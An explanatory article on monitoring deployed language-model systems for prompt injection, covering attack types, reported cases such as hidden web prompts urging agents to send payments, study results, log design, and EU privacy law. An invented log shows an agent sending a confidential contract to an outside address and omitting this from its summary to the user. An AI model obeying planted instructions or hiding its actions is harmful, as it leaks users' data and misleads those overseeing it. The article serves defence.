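# Monitoring deployed language model systems for prompt injection: logs, alerts, decoys and repeat offenders

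## What prompt injection is and what a monitor can see

Prompt injection is text that causes a language model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator (the company or person running the system) or its user. The attacker may be a customer who persuades a shop's chatbot to break its rules, or a stranger who hides a sentence in a web page for someone's assistant to read. Developers can make such attacks harder but have found no way to rule them out, so operators also monitor their systems by keeping records, looking for signs of attack and investigating. How much they can see depends on how text reaches the model.

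### One stream of text

A company that runs a support assistant, here called the operator, gives it standing instructions, usually called the system prompt. These might tell it to answer questions about orders and never discuss other customers. When a user types a question, the software around the model may also fetch material such as a help article or an old email. The software then joins all these pieces into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, with markers to show which part came from whom. The model writes its reply one token at a time, predicting each from everything before it. Training teaches it to give the operator's part more weight, but this is a learned tendency, and the markers are themselves only tokens in the sequence.

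SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, but it has a proper fix. In an SQL injection attack, a visitor types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's input separate from the command so that the database never treats input as a command. In December 2025 the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned developers not to expect an equivalent fix for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argued that a model only predicts the next token and has no separate categories for data and instructions, so prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. He called the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with fewer privileges can persuade to use its privileges for them. He advised developers to use ordinary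 code to limit what the system can do, to monitor it, and to keep language models out of jobs that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

That argument rests on design, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the same weakness inside models. They trained small classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal state, whose text it was processing. The training passages were identical except for the markers around them, so the classifiers could learn only from the markers. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. The model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning, 83% with every marker removed, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. The scores depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the markers. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2%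 where the classifiers found least confusion about the source to 70% where they found most. This fits the judgement in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are good practice but create no hard security boundary.

### Who the attacker is

Direct injection is prompt injection sent by the system's own user. For example, a shop's assistant may be allowed to issue refunds up to a fixed amount. A customer sends it a message disguised as a notice from management lifting the limit, and the model treats the notice as real and issues a refund above the limit.

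In a real case from late May 2026, instructions spread on Telegram for taking over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the attacker connected from an internet address near the target's home town, asked for a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker could use the code to reset the password. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) says attackers may have been using the flaw since 17 April. Meta said 20,225 accounts were potentially affected, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*. Meta also said that the assistant had worked as intended, but a bug elsewhere skipped the check of the new address against the one on file. Willison (2026), a developer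 who has written about prompt injection since 2022, thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection.

He has a point, since the attackers do not seem to have talked the model out of any rule. The case is still useful for monitoring. The messages read like those of any locked-out customer, so a program looking for suspicious wording would probably have passed them. The password reset was odd, though, because it went to an address that the account had never used.

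Indirect injection is prompt injection hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. It matters most for agents, which are language model systems that take actions by calling tools. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs, and ordinary software then carries out the action, such as sending an email or running code.

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described live sites built to manipulate other people's agents in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One site posed as the documentation of a Python library and targeted coding assistants, according to Paganini (2026), *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*. In such an attack, a developer would ask an agent to find a suitable library, and the agent would search and open the page. The page's text would then enter the model's context, including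 hidden instructions to make a payment that a browser never displays. If the model followed them, it would write a call to whatever payment tool the developer had connected, and the developer might never learn of it. SC Media reported that Zscaler traced the operation to one GitHub account with ten repositories tied to such sites, and that the sums requested were small.

Besides web pages, injections can arrive through files and tools. The firm Forever Security found an instruction file for coding agents, disguised as engineering notes, in a customer's downloads folder and stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Attackers also publish tools that carry injections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reported that 22% of the tool servers Ox Security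 had already flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions; the share among all tool servers would be far smaller. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, noted that an attack may work without any input from the user.

An operator responding to an injection needs to know who supplied the text, and the account name alone will not always identify that person. The account holder is the suspect in direct injection but usually the victim in indirect injection, when suspending the account would punish the wrong person. There are exceptions, such as David C's example of a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV. If the recruiter uploads that CV, the account holder is innocent, but if the applicant uploads it through a portal, the account holder wrote the attack. In the Instagram case, the account named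 in the chat belonged to the victim, while somebody else was typing.

### Attempt and compromise

An injection that reaches the system is an attempt, and it becomes a compromise if the model acts on it. Most attempts fail, and evidence of an attempt appears in different places from evidence of a compromise.

| Where to look | What an operator may find | What it is evidence of | What it can miss |
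|---|---|---|---|
| User input | The wording of a direct injection | An attempt | Attacks phrased as ordinary requests; all indirect injection |
| Retrieved text | Instructions planted in a page, email, file or tool result | An attempt | Whether the model acted on them |
| Model output | An answer that leaves the task, or leaked instructions | Often a compromise | Harmful actions that the answer omits |
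| Tool call | An action the user never asked for; a run of failed calls | A compromise; failed calls may point to an attempt in progress | Attacks that only slant the answer |
| Network traffic | Data going to an unfamiliar address | A compromise, possibly after the data has gone | Misuse of services the agent normally contacts |

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) took 100 different injections from real web pages and had 13 models summarise the pages, each in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, about 1.6%. Closed commercial models did so in 0.6% of runs and small open models in 4.2%, rising to 8% when the small models received the page as plain text, without the markup that shows which parts are hidden. The average is low partly because about a quarter of the runs that used the raw server response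 ended in an error, as the page was too long. Summarising is also a mild test because it gives the models no tools to misuse.

Skilled, persistent attackers succeed more often than malicious text left on a page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3%, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Every model was successfully attacked at least once, which matters more than the exact rates because newer models have since replaced these. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any clue in its final answer to the user. An operator who keeps only final answers would have little chance of noticing such an attack.

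An attack can succeed even when the model's answer warns about it. In six of Khodayari and Acharya's runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction and complied with it anyway.

### How common attacks are

Nobody outside the companies concerned can count direct injections, because they occur in private traffic. The open web is easier to search. In April 2026 Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a study of Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. The study first searched for phrases typical of injections. Google's model Gemini then classified the intent of each match and judged whether the text belonged on the page, and people reviewed the results. The phrase search alone was nearly useless for counting injections, because most matches came from research papers, security articles and blog posts about prompt injection.

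The remaining injections were mostly unsophisticated. Google found pranks, guidance from site owners on how to summarise their pages, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and text meant to drive AI systems away. A small number of injections were written to steal data, and some to get the reader's files deleted. Google repeated the scan on successive versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

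Google gave that rise as a percentage, without the counts behind it, and the archive leaves out most social media. An increase is believable, but its size is harder to interpret because planted text clusters heavily. Khodayari and Acharya found one host with 2,180 injections, and a few such sites could change a total by a third.

The same month, the security company Forcepoint reported ten injections that its researchers had verified on live sites. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani sorted them by apparent aim, including payment fraud, theft of access keys, deletion of files and suppression of AI summaries. One gave an agent step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000. Most were in page comments, metadata or text styled to be invisible. Sewani observed that the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do, so an agent that can pay or run commands is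 a better target than one that can only summarise. He presented the ten as proof that attackers have weaponised the technique. This is a stronger conclusion than Google's, and some of his examples don't support it well. One page asks the model for a poem about corn, which Google's researchers might well have classed as a prank.

Khodayari and Acharya searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from Common Crawl, and checked 31,206 matches. About half were real injections: 15,387 of them, on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl part, they found injections on roughly eight pages per million addresses. This is a lower bound, since the search relied on known phrases and would miss disguised or non-English text. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never show. Thousands were defensive, written to protect personal data or copyright or to expose bots, and 13 aimed to steal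 data. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* reports that a more recent Signals Corps scan of 217 million server responses found nearly 8,000 sites sending technical headers addressed to AI systems, only some of them manipulative.

All these scans count planted text rather than successful attacks. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described a scam page with hidden text meant to get the page past an AI advertising reviewer. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed reviewer. An operator also cannot take an attack rate from these figures, because that rate depends on which pages the operator's agents open and who has a reason to attack them.

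### What the four practices can reveal

Operators rely on four practices, each covering a different part of the problem. One is logging, which records the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. David C recommended logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including full inputs and outputs, and pointed out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal them early. A good log lets an investigator reconstruct a compromise months later, but it doesn't alert anyone by itself, and it accumulates private conversations.

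A detector, a program that rates how likely an item is to be an injection, can examine user input and retrieved text as they arrive and raise alerts. These alerts identify attempts, whether or not they succeed. Shire and Kim (2026) note in *PIDS-Bench* that text that gets past a detector has not necessarily changed what the model does. They also found that one detector with excellent headline scores flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts. Detectors that also examine tool calls come closer to catching compromises.

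A decoy is something an operator plants that no legitimate task should touch, such as a fake password or a fake tool, so that any contact with it raises an alert. Because a model normally has to act before it touches a decoy, such an alert is better evidence of compromise than a high suspicion score on a piece of text. The absence of alerts is only weak evidence that the system is safe, since an attacker who wants a refund, for example, has no reason to use a planted password.

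Tracking accounts links requests over time, so the operator can recognise twenty failed attempts by one person as a campaign instead of twenty small oddities. It suits direct injection, where the operator can warn or suspend the attacker, but it becomes less effective once the attacker opens a new account. For indirect injection, the operator has to track the source of the text, because a system that counts only by account will flag ten customers as repeat offenders when their agents have all read the same poisoned page.

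## What to record for each request

Logs that developers keep for debugging or billing may hold little more than the model's name, response time and token count. An investigator also needs to know what an attacker sent, how it reached the model and what the agent did next.

Operators can start from two sets of published guidance. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, advises developers in its *Logging Cheat Sheet* to record "when, where, who and what" for every event and to give all events from one user action a shared identifier. This guidance is for ordinary applications and does not mention language models. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, covers them in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. A span is a record of a single operation, such as one call to a model or one use of a tool, and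 the spans for one request together form a trace.

The conventions include fields for the conversation, the model, the messages, the retrieved documents, and each tool call's arguments and results, but the fields that hold content are off by default because content is bulky and often sensitive. An operator who uses a compatible library with its default settings can see that an agent called its email tool, but not who received the email.

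The field names are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, describes how version 1.37 of the conventions replaced a separate event for each message with three combined fields. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Operators should record the schema version in every entry, because a search that uses current field names may miss attacks logged under older ones.

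### The fields

| Field | Question it answers | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time, with UTC offset | When did each step happen? | The order of events across servers |
| Request and session identifiers | Which steps belong together? | The link between an email the agent read and a payment it made |
| Pseudonymous user identifier | Whose account was it? | Repeated attempts from one account; the list of victims to contact |
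| Model and version | Which model answered? | Whether a model update let an old attack through |
| System-prompt version | What rules applied at the time? | Whether the model broke a rule or had none to break |
| Text segments, each with its source | Who supplied each piece of text? | The difference between direct and indirect injection |
| Retrieved document identifiers | Which page, file or email was it? | Other users whose agents read the same item |
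| Tool calls, arguments and results | What did the agent try to do? | Most of the evidence of a compromise |
| Detector name, version and score | Which items did a detector check, and how did they score? | Whether the detector misjudged the attack or never ran on it |
| Action taken | Did the system allow, block or hold the item? | Whether a high score had any consequence |
| Final effect | What changed outside the system? | Whether an attempt became a compromise |

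Several of these details are easy to get slightly wrong. OWASP's *Application Logging Vocabulary Cheat Sheet* tells developers to include the UTC offset in every timestamp, but most of its sample entries omit it. OpenTelemetry has one field for the model name the operator requested and another for the model that answered, and an investigator needs the second. OpenTelemetry's April 2026 list has a field for the system prompt's text but none for the prompt's version number. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging the version, which also saves space if the operator stores the text of each version once.

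Detector records vary by vendor. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* has optional fields for a score and a policy version. In related documentation, Microsoft advises attaching each record to the model call or tool call the detector protects, so that an investigator can tell which check covered which step. Google Cloud's *View Model Armor trace spans*, which covers Google's screening service, lists the decision, the reason, the policy and the filters that matched, but no numeric score or detector version.

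Evidence of a request's final effect has to come from outside the model. The agent's answer is poor evidence, because a skilled attacker can keep any sign of the attack out of it. A tool result is better, but a mail server can report "accepted" for a message that is never delivered. The best evidence is a record from the system that changed, such as a delivery receipt or a bank's transaction list.

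OWASP also warns against leaving out known users, such as hired penetration testers. It suggests flagging their events instead.

### An attack traced through its log entry

In this invented example, an employee asks an office agent to summarise her unread email. One message, from a stranger, contains hidden text. The log entry describes that text instead of reproducing it.

```json
{
  "schema_version": "3",
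  "request_id": "req-5521",
  "session_id": "ses-208",
  "time": "2026-11-12T09:14:03+00:00",
  "user": "u-7f3a",
  "model": "example-model-2026-10-01",
  "system_prompt_version": "mail-assistant-14",
  "segments": [
    {"id": "seg-1", "source": "operator", "ref": "mail-assistant-14"},
    {"id": "seg-2", "source": "user",
     "text": "Summarise my unread email."},
    {"id": "seg-3", "source": "external email", "from_call": "call-1",
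     "document": "email-8841", "sender": "billing@supplier.example",
     "hash": "9c1f...",
     "text": "[invoice query; hidden text asks for the newest contract
              to go to archive@outside.example]"},
    {"id": "seg-4", "source": "internal file", "from_call": "call-2",
     "document": "file-310", "text": "[contract]"}
  ],
  "tool_calls": [
    {"id": "call-1", "time": "09:14:04", "tool": "read_email",
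     "arguments": {"filter": "unread"}, "result": "seg-3"},
    {"id": "call-2", "time": "09:14:07", "tool": "search_files",
     "arguments": {"query": "newest contract"}, "result": "seg-4"},
    {"id": "call-3", "time": "09:14:10", "tool": "send_email",
     "arguments": {"to": "archive@outside.example",
                   "attachment": "file-310"},
     "result": "accepted as message-9917"}
  ],
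  "detections": [
    {"target": "seg-2", "detector": "inject-check", "version": "2.3",
     "score": 0.02, "threshold": 0.80, "action": "allow"},
    {"target": "seg-3", "detector": "inject-check", "version": "2.3",
     "score": 0.61, "threshold": 0.80, "action": "allow"}
  ],
  "answer": "You have one unread email, a question about an invoice.",
  "final_effect": "mail server delivered message-9917 at 09:14:12"
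}
```

Suppose ten days later the other party to the contract asks why a stranger has a copy. The investigator searches tool arguments for file-310 and finds call-3, which sent the file to an outside address. The final effect confirms that the message arrived, so this is a compromise. In seg-2, the employee asked only for a summary and gave no address.

The investigator then searches everything the model had read before call-3 for that address. It appears only in seg-3, an email from an outside sender (email-8841) that call-1 fetched. This is therefore indirect injection, and the employee is a victim. The agent's answer mentioned the invoice but not the email it had sent, so she had no reason to complain.

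The detections show why nothing stopped the attack. The detector checked the email and scored it 0.61, below the threshold of 0.80. There is no detection for call-3, so no detector checked the outgoing email with the contract attached. That gap may be easier to fix than the threshold. Finally, the investigator searches other requests for the hash of seg-3, because identical text has the same hash even though the email has a different identifier in each mailbox.

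### Labelling where text came from

That trace was possible because the log recorded the source of every segment. Many applications could lose this information without anyone noticing, since they join all the text into one sequence before calling the model. If they log only the joined text, an investigator has to guess where the email ended and the user's question began.

The software has to attach the source label when it fetches the text. It should base the label on the channel the text arrived through, never on the text itself, because an injection may be written to look like a message from the operator. OpenTelemetry's message format records whether a message came from the user, the model or a tool, but if a tool returns forty emails in one result, each email needs its own label.

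Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested what happens when one such link is missing. They took 64 saved actions from agents working in a simulated bank. The agents had been told to cite the inputs behind each action using short labels, which a separate table matched to records. Two language models then read the logs and had to identify the record each agent had cited.

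In 28 of the cases, the answer depended on the table. Without the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 should have replied that the evidence was insufficient, but it named a source in 26 of these cases and was right in 22. An investigator reading those answers could not tell the 22 correct guesses from the four mistakes. With the table, the model gave a correct and supported answer in 24 cases but still made four unsupported claims. A simple program that matched strings and looked up labels made no errors with or without the table, which suggests leaving this part of an investigation to ordinary code.

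The study removed the table on purpose, so it doesn't show how often real logs lack one. A citation also records only what the agent reported, which may differ from what caused its action. Rerunning the request without the suspect text is one way to test the cause, but Yun and colleagues had only one case that qualified for such a test. Operators can't count on a replay to supply what the log left out, because that incident didn't recur in two runs even when nothing was changed.

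### How much text to keep

David C of the NCSC suggested that operators may need to log full inputs and outputs. The UK Home Office tells its developers to log selected fields rather than full requests and responses, which can contain secrets. Both concerns are reasonable, and operators can choose between several logging designs.

| Design | Can an investigator read the attack? | Can the operator score it again with a new detector? | What it can match across requests | What a leak exposes |
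|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Yes | Yes | Copies and variants | Everything users and documents contained |
| Redacted text | Mostly | Roughly, since redaction can change the score | Copies and most variants | Whatever the redaction missed |
| Full text for flagged items only | Only if a detector flagged it | Only flagged items | Variants among flagged items | Flagged text, including harmless items |
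| Metadata with hashes | No | No | Exact copies | Who did what and when; short texts that someone can guess |

Crude redaction can destroy evidence. In the worked entry, the outside address appears in both the email and the tool call, and that match is the strongest sign of where the instruction came from. Replacing both addresses with the word "address" would erase the match, but replacing each address with its own consistent code would preserve it. OWASP's list of data that developers should not log directly includes bank account numbers, though in a payment fraud the account number may be the main evidence. It can be replaced with a consistent code too, with the original kept in a more restricted store.

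An operator that keeps full text only for flagged items can't learn from the attacks its detector missed or estimate the detector's recall. The email scored 0.61 against a threshold of 0.80, so this design would have discarded its text. Keeping a random sample of unflagged items helps with estimating recall, but the sample will rarely include the specific attack under investigation.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests recording metadata and a hashed copy of the prompt where full prompts are too sensitive to keep. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, which is always the same for identical text but changes completely if a single character changes. Investigators can therefore use hashes to find an identical email in ten mailboxes, but not if the attacker adds each recipient's first name. Hashes work best on separate segments of the prompt, because a hash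 of the whole prompt would change with every user's question. If someone still has the original email, the hash can also show that nobody has altered it.

Hashes don't make text anonymous. Anyone who obtains the log can hash a list of likely messages and look for matches, which works well on short, predictable text. A keyed hash, which mixes in a secret key, prevents this unless the key leaks.

To find variants of an attack, an operator can store a similarity hash, which gives similar codes to texts with similar wording. An operator can also store an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so operators can use them to match attacks that have been reworded or translated. This similarity also leaks content, because someone who holds a stored embedding can compute embeddings for guesses and see which comes closest, or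 train a model to reconstruct the text. Operators should protect embeddings as carefully as the prompts they came from.

A mixture will probably work best for most operators. They can keep metadata and hashes for every request, and store the full text separately, encrypted, for perhaps two weeks. They can keep the text longer if a detector, a complaint or an odd tool call flags the request. OpenTelemetry recommends a similar pattern for production systems with sensitive or bulky data, in which the span holds only a reference to content stored elsewhere. In the example above, the complaint came after ten days, so the text would still have been available. After three weeks, the investigator would have had only the metadata and the tool calls, assuming those included arguments.

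### Protecting the log

A log of private conversations and company files is worth stealing. Encryption protects it if someone takes a disk or a backup, but not against an intruder who has the same access as the application. One remedy is to give the application a key that can only encrypt and keep the decryption key elsewhere, so a compromised application can add entries but not read old ones.

Separating access to metadata from access to request text limits what staff can see. Most analysts need only metadata for daily work and can ask for the text of a particular request when a case requires it. OWASP advises recording and monitoring all access to logs, and possibly requiring approval first.

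The access records need protection too, since an employee who snoops might delete the record of what he opened. Operators can make tampering detectable by including in each record a hash of the previous one. If someone changes or removes a record, the hash in the next one no longer matches. Someone who controls the whole system could still recompute the hashes or delete the latest records, so the operator should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that person can't change.

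Automatic deletion has to include backups and exported copies, which OWASP counts as part of the log. Destroying an encryption key is often easier than finding every copy, so an operator could encrypt each day's text with a separate key and destroy that key when the retention period ends. If the operator also chains the main log, it should chain hashes of the content, not the content itself, so that deleting the content doesn't break the chain. The next section covers the legal grounds for keeping text and the length of the retention period.

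Log entries can also contain attacks on whoever reads them. OWASP's *Implement Security Logging and Monitoring* tells developers to ensure that untrusted text cannot run as code in the log viewer. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) found that language models reading logs are also vulnerable to prompt injection.

### How logs fail

A tutorial by Jekels, in *The Open Source AI Security Series*, shows how easily secrets get into logs. Its deliberately vulnerable demonstration app has a password in its system prompt, which Jekels warns readers not to do. The logging code copies the full system prompt into every entry, so the password appears in both log samples he prints. He also suggests forwarding logs to outside monitoring services, which would send them the password too. An operator can check for this failure by searching the logs for known secrets. Logging the system prompt's version instead of its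 text would have kept the password out of these logs, but secrets can also arrive through tool arguments and results.

The same code has a less obvious fault, which is that it uses one field, "risk_score", for two detectors. The field holds the input scanner's score if that scanner blocks the request, but if the request passes, the output scanner's score overwrites it. Jekels noticed that his scores were always 0.0 or 1.0 and wanted to find out why, but his log no longer has the input scores for requests that passed, which he would need.

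Busy systems often keep only a fraction of their traces to save money, which can leave an attack out of the logs entirely. If an operator keeps 1% of requests at random, a successful attack request has a 99% chance of going unrecorded. An attacker who succeeds on the twentieth attempt has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of leaving no record of any attempt.

It is hard to keep only some records without losing attacks. Some systems decide whether to keep a span when it starts. For a model call, the fields OpenTelemetry lists for that decision are the operation, provider, model, server address and port, none of which distinguishes an attack from an ordinary request. Deciding at the end lets the system use scores and tool calls, but it may still lose attacks if it follows the common rule of keeping errors and a small share of everything else. In the logging tool that the security company Mend documents,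 a blocked prompt does not count as an error, because the check worked as intended, so this rule would discard most blocked attacks.

OpenTelemetry says that software for uploading full content should run regardless of the sampling decision. That can save the text, but nobody will find it if the only reference to it is on a span that the system discards. The operator should therefore store the request identifier with the text. It is safer to keep metadata for every request, and arguments for every tool call that can send, pay or delete. The operator can find missing records by comparing totals. If the mail server sent 900 messages for the agent but the log contains nine calls to the email tool, sampling has removed the rest.

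A detector update can change the number of alerts even when the traffic stays the same. Suppose version 2.4 of the detector in the example scores the same email 0.86 instead of 0.61. With the threshold still at 0.80, alerts may double overnight. An analyst who sees only scores could mistake the increase for a new attack campaign, or conclude a month later that attacks had been rare before the update. If the increase starts when the update is released and affects all kinds of users equally, the detector is the likely cause.

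Recording the version shows when the detector changed, but to compare old and new scores, the operator has to run both versions on the same stored texts, which is impossible if it kept only hashes. A vendor may also update a hosted detector without announcing it. An operator can catch this by sending the detector the same small set of test texts every day, since any lasting change in their scores must come from the detector.

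## Privacy and law when prompts are kept and read

People tell chatbots about their health, money and marriages, often in more detail than they would type into a search box. A log of full prompts contains all of this, along with information about people who never used the system. In the worked example above, an employee asked for a summary of her inbox, which put a stranger's email and another company's contract in the operator's records.

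The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) list prompt monitoring among the measures that organisations using language models can take against privacy risks. They also warn that people often cannot find out whether such a system has used their data. Reading prompts to catch attackers may therefore both protect users and intrude on their privacy. EU law requires the operator to justify holding the data, while the most relevant US laws govern who may listen in on a conversation.

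### Whose data it is and who is responsible

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about anyone who can be identified directly or indirectly, including through an account number or an online identifier. It still covers a log that replaces names with pseudonyms, such as "u-7f3a" in the example, as long as the operator can link the pseudonym to an account.

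A log with names replaced by codes may not be personal data for everyone who receives it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this question in September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, and the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks. The Board had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no key. The court held that whether such data are personal for a given holder depends on whether that holder has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. noyb's *GDPR Reform Draft Analysis v2* (2025) calls this the "relative" approach. The court added that the Board's duty to tell people who would receive their comments depended on what the Board knew when it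 collected them, not on whether Deloitte could identify the commenters.

The ruling in EDPS v SRB helps the recipients of attack records more than it helps operators. If an operator sends a security company the hidden text from a malicious email without the mailbox identifiers, the company may hold no personal data. But removing those identifiers is not enough if the text itself identifies someone, as prompts often do. For example, a user who wants help with a letter will probably paste in the address too.

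The operator also has to identify the controller, who decides why and how to use the data and carries most of the legal duties. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. According to the EDPS's *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), which gives guidance to EU institutions, a controller's role includes deciding which data to collect and how long to process them. The guidance also warns that the EU AI Act's terms "provider" and "deployer" do not correspond to "controller" and "processor".

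A shop that logs conversations with its support assistant is the controller of that log. The company supplying the model is normally the shop's processor when it generates answers. If that company also keeps the prompts for a period it chooses, to look for abuse, it is probably a controller for that use, even if the contract calls it a processor. A customer who wants a conversation deleted may then have to ask both companies.

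### Finding a legal basis

The GDPR provides six legal bases for using personal data. Consent suits security monitoring poorly because an attacker could refuse it. Private operators usually rely on legitimate interests, which allows processing that is necessary for a genuine interest unless the rights and interests of the people concerned outweigh it. Recital 49, in the preamble, recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, but only for processing that is strictly necessary and proportionate. Its examples include preventing unauthorised access and the spread of malicious code. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so they generally use the separate basis for tasks in the public interest.

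Recital 49 of the GDPR supports keeping prompts to catch an attacker who is trying to steal data or misuse a tool. It gives weaker support for keeping them to catch a user who coaxes a shop's chatbot into writing rude poems, which may embarrass the shop but don't threaten its network. The shop still has an interest in stopping this, but that probably doesn't justify keeping everyone's conversations.

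In the 2016 case Breyer, the EU Court of Justice accepted that German federal bodies might have a legitimate interest in keeping visitors' IP addresses to protect their websites. An IP address reveals much less than a conversation, so the same argument may not justify keeping full prompts.

Necessity is likely to be the hardest part of the test. An operator has to ask whether a less intrusive method would work about as well. The investigator in the worked example needed the tool calls and the text of one email, but not everything else the employee had asked that month.

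An operator that handles 10,000 requests a day will hold 140,000 at any time if it keeps full text for two weeks, and 3.65 million if it keeps the text for a year. If nine in ten of its investigations start within two weeks of the attack, the extra 3.5 million requests help with only the remaining tenth, and metadata might be enough for some of those. Few operators will know what share of their investigations start that soon unless they record how long after an attack each one began. That record would also be useful evidence if a regulator asked why they chose their retention period.

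The related principle of data minimisation applies to each field in a log. An operator can count injection attempts per account without keeping their text, and a detector can score a message in memory without storing it. The GDPR still applies to that scan, but scanning without storage leaves much less data for anyone to steal or misuse.

### Health, politics and other special categories

The GDPR prohibits processing data about health, political opinions, religion, sex life and certain other subjects unless a specific exception applies. The exceptions don't include legitimate interests or network security. In Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (2023), the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Read literally, the ruling could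 apply to almost any large log of full prompts, since an operator can't stop users from mentioning an illness.

One legal exception covers data needed for legal claims, which may help with a flagged attack but not with a million harmless conversations. Some organisations tell people not to enter such data. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, does this for staff using GPT@EC, the European Commission's internal chatbot service. According to the Ombudsman's *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025), staff must also fill in a form when they find documents that contain such data. This may work in a small office with trained staff, but customers of a public chatbot will ignore the instruction, and strangers who email the office will never see it. Current law offers no complete solution, so operators have good reason to scan text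 without storing it and to quickly delete whatever they do store.

### Notice, impact assessment and deletion

Operators must tell users why they keep prompts, on what legal basis, for how long and who receives them. The notice should say plainly that an analyst may read conversations, because users would not learn this from the phrase "security purposes" alone. Telling users that monitoring exists helps attackers little, because the operator need not publish its detector's rules or thresholds.

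People whose data arrive through a document or an email also have a right to this information. The GDPR makes an exception if informing each of them would take disproportionate effort, as it often would for everyone named in an inbox. The operator must still protect their interests, for example by publishing the information.

An operator must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk. European regulators have published nine criteria for high risk and generally expect an assessment when two of them apply. Logging all employee prompts probably meets at least three, because it is systematic monitoring, employees cannot easily refuse it, and the text may be sensitive.

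The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but the operator has to delete data it no longer needs. Users can also ask for erasure or object to the processing. The operator can refuse an attacker's request if it needs the data as evidence for a legal claim, but this exception doesn't cover a whole log just because some of it might one day be useful in court.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

Some of these rules may change. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position on a reform of the GDPR. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament before the reform can become law.

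The European Commission originally proposed changing the definition of personal data. The Austrian privacy group noyb objected that the proposed wording seemed to go further than EDPS v SRB. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would keep the existing definition and add an Article 25a explaining when pseudonymised data are personal. The same data could be personal for a controller and its processors, but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone.

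Critics of the GDPR change expect a much larger effect. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports noyb's warning that user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data were personal. According to Lewis Silkin, an operator that can link a log to its accounts would still have to treat it as personal data, so the change would mainly make it easier to share attack records. The risk noyb describes comes from companies that could identify people but say they can't. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, has accepted that whether data are personal depends on who holds them. Barczentewicz argues in *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse* that the Board's draft guidance is too vague to give businesses much certainty.

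The Paypers reports that the Council's text also includes an Article 88bis, under which companies using or training AI would be presumed to have an overriding legitimate interest. This would add little for security monitoring, where the interest is already easy to show. A separate exception for sensitive data could matter more. SCL, a technology law publication, reports that it would cover developing and operating AI systems and that the Council added safeguards. Depending on the final wording, the exception might make it easier to lawfully keep prompts that contain health information, though keeping a security log may not count as operating an AI system.

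Operators must now notify the regulator of a data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The Council would also extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only if a high risk is likely. Operators would probably still have to report the theft of a log of full conversations, but they might not have to report the theft of metadata and keyed hashes.

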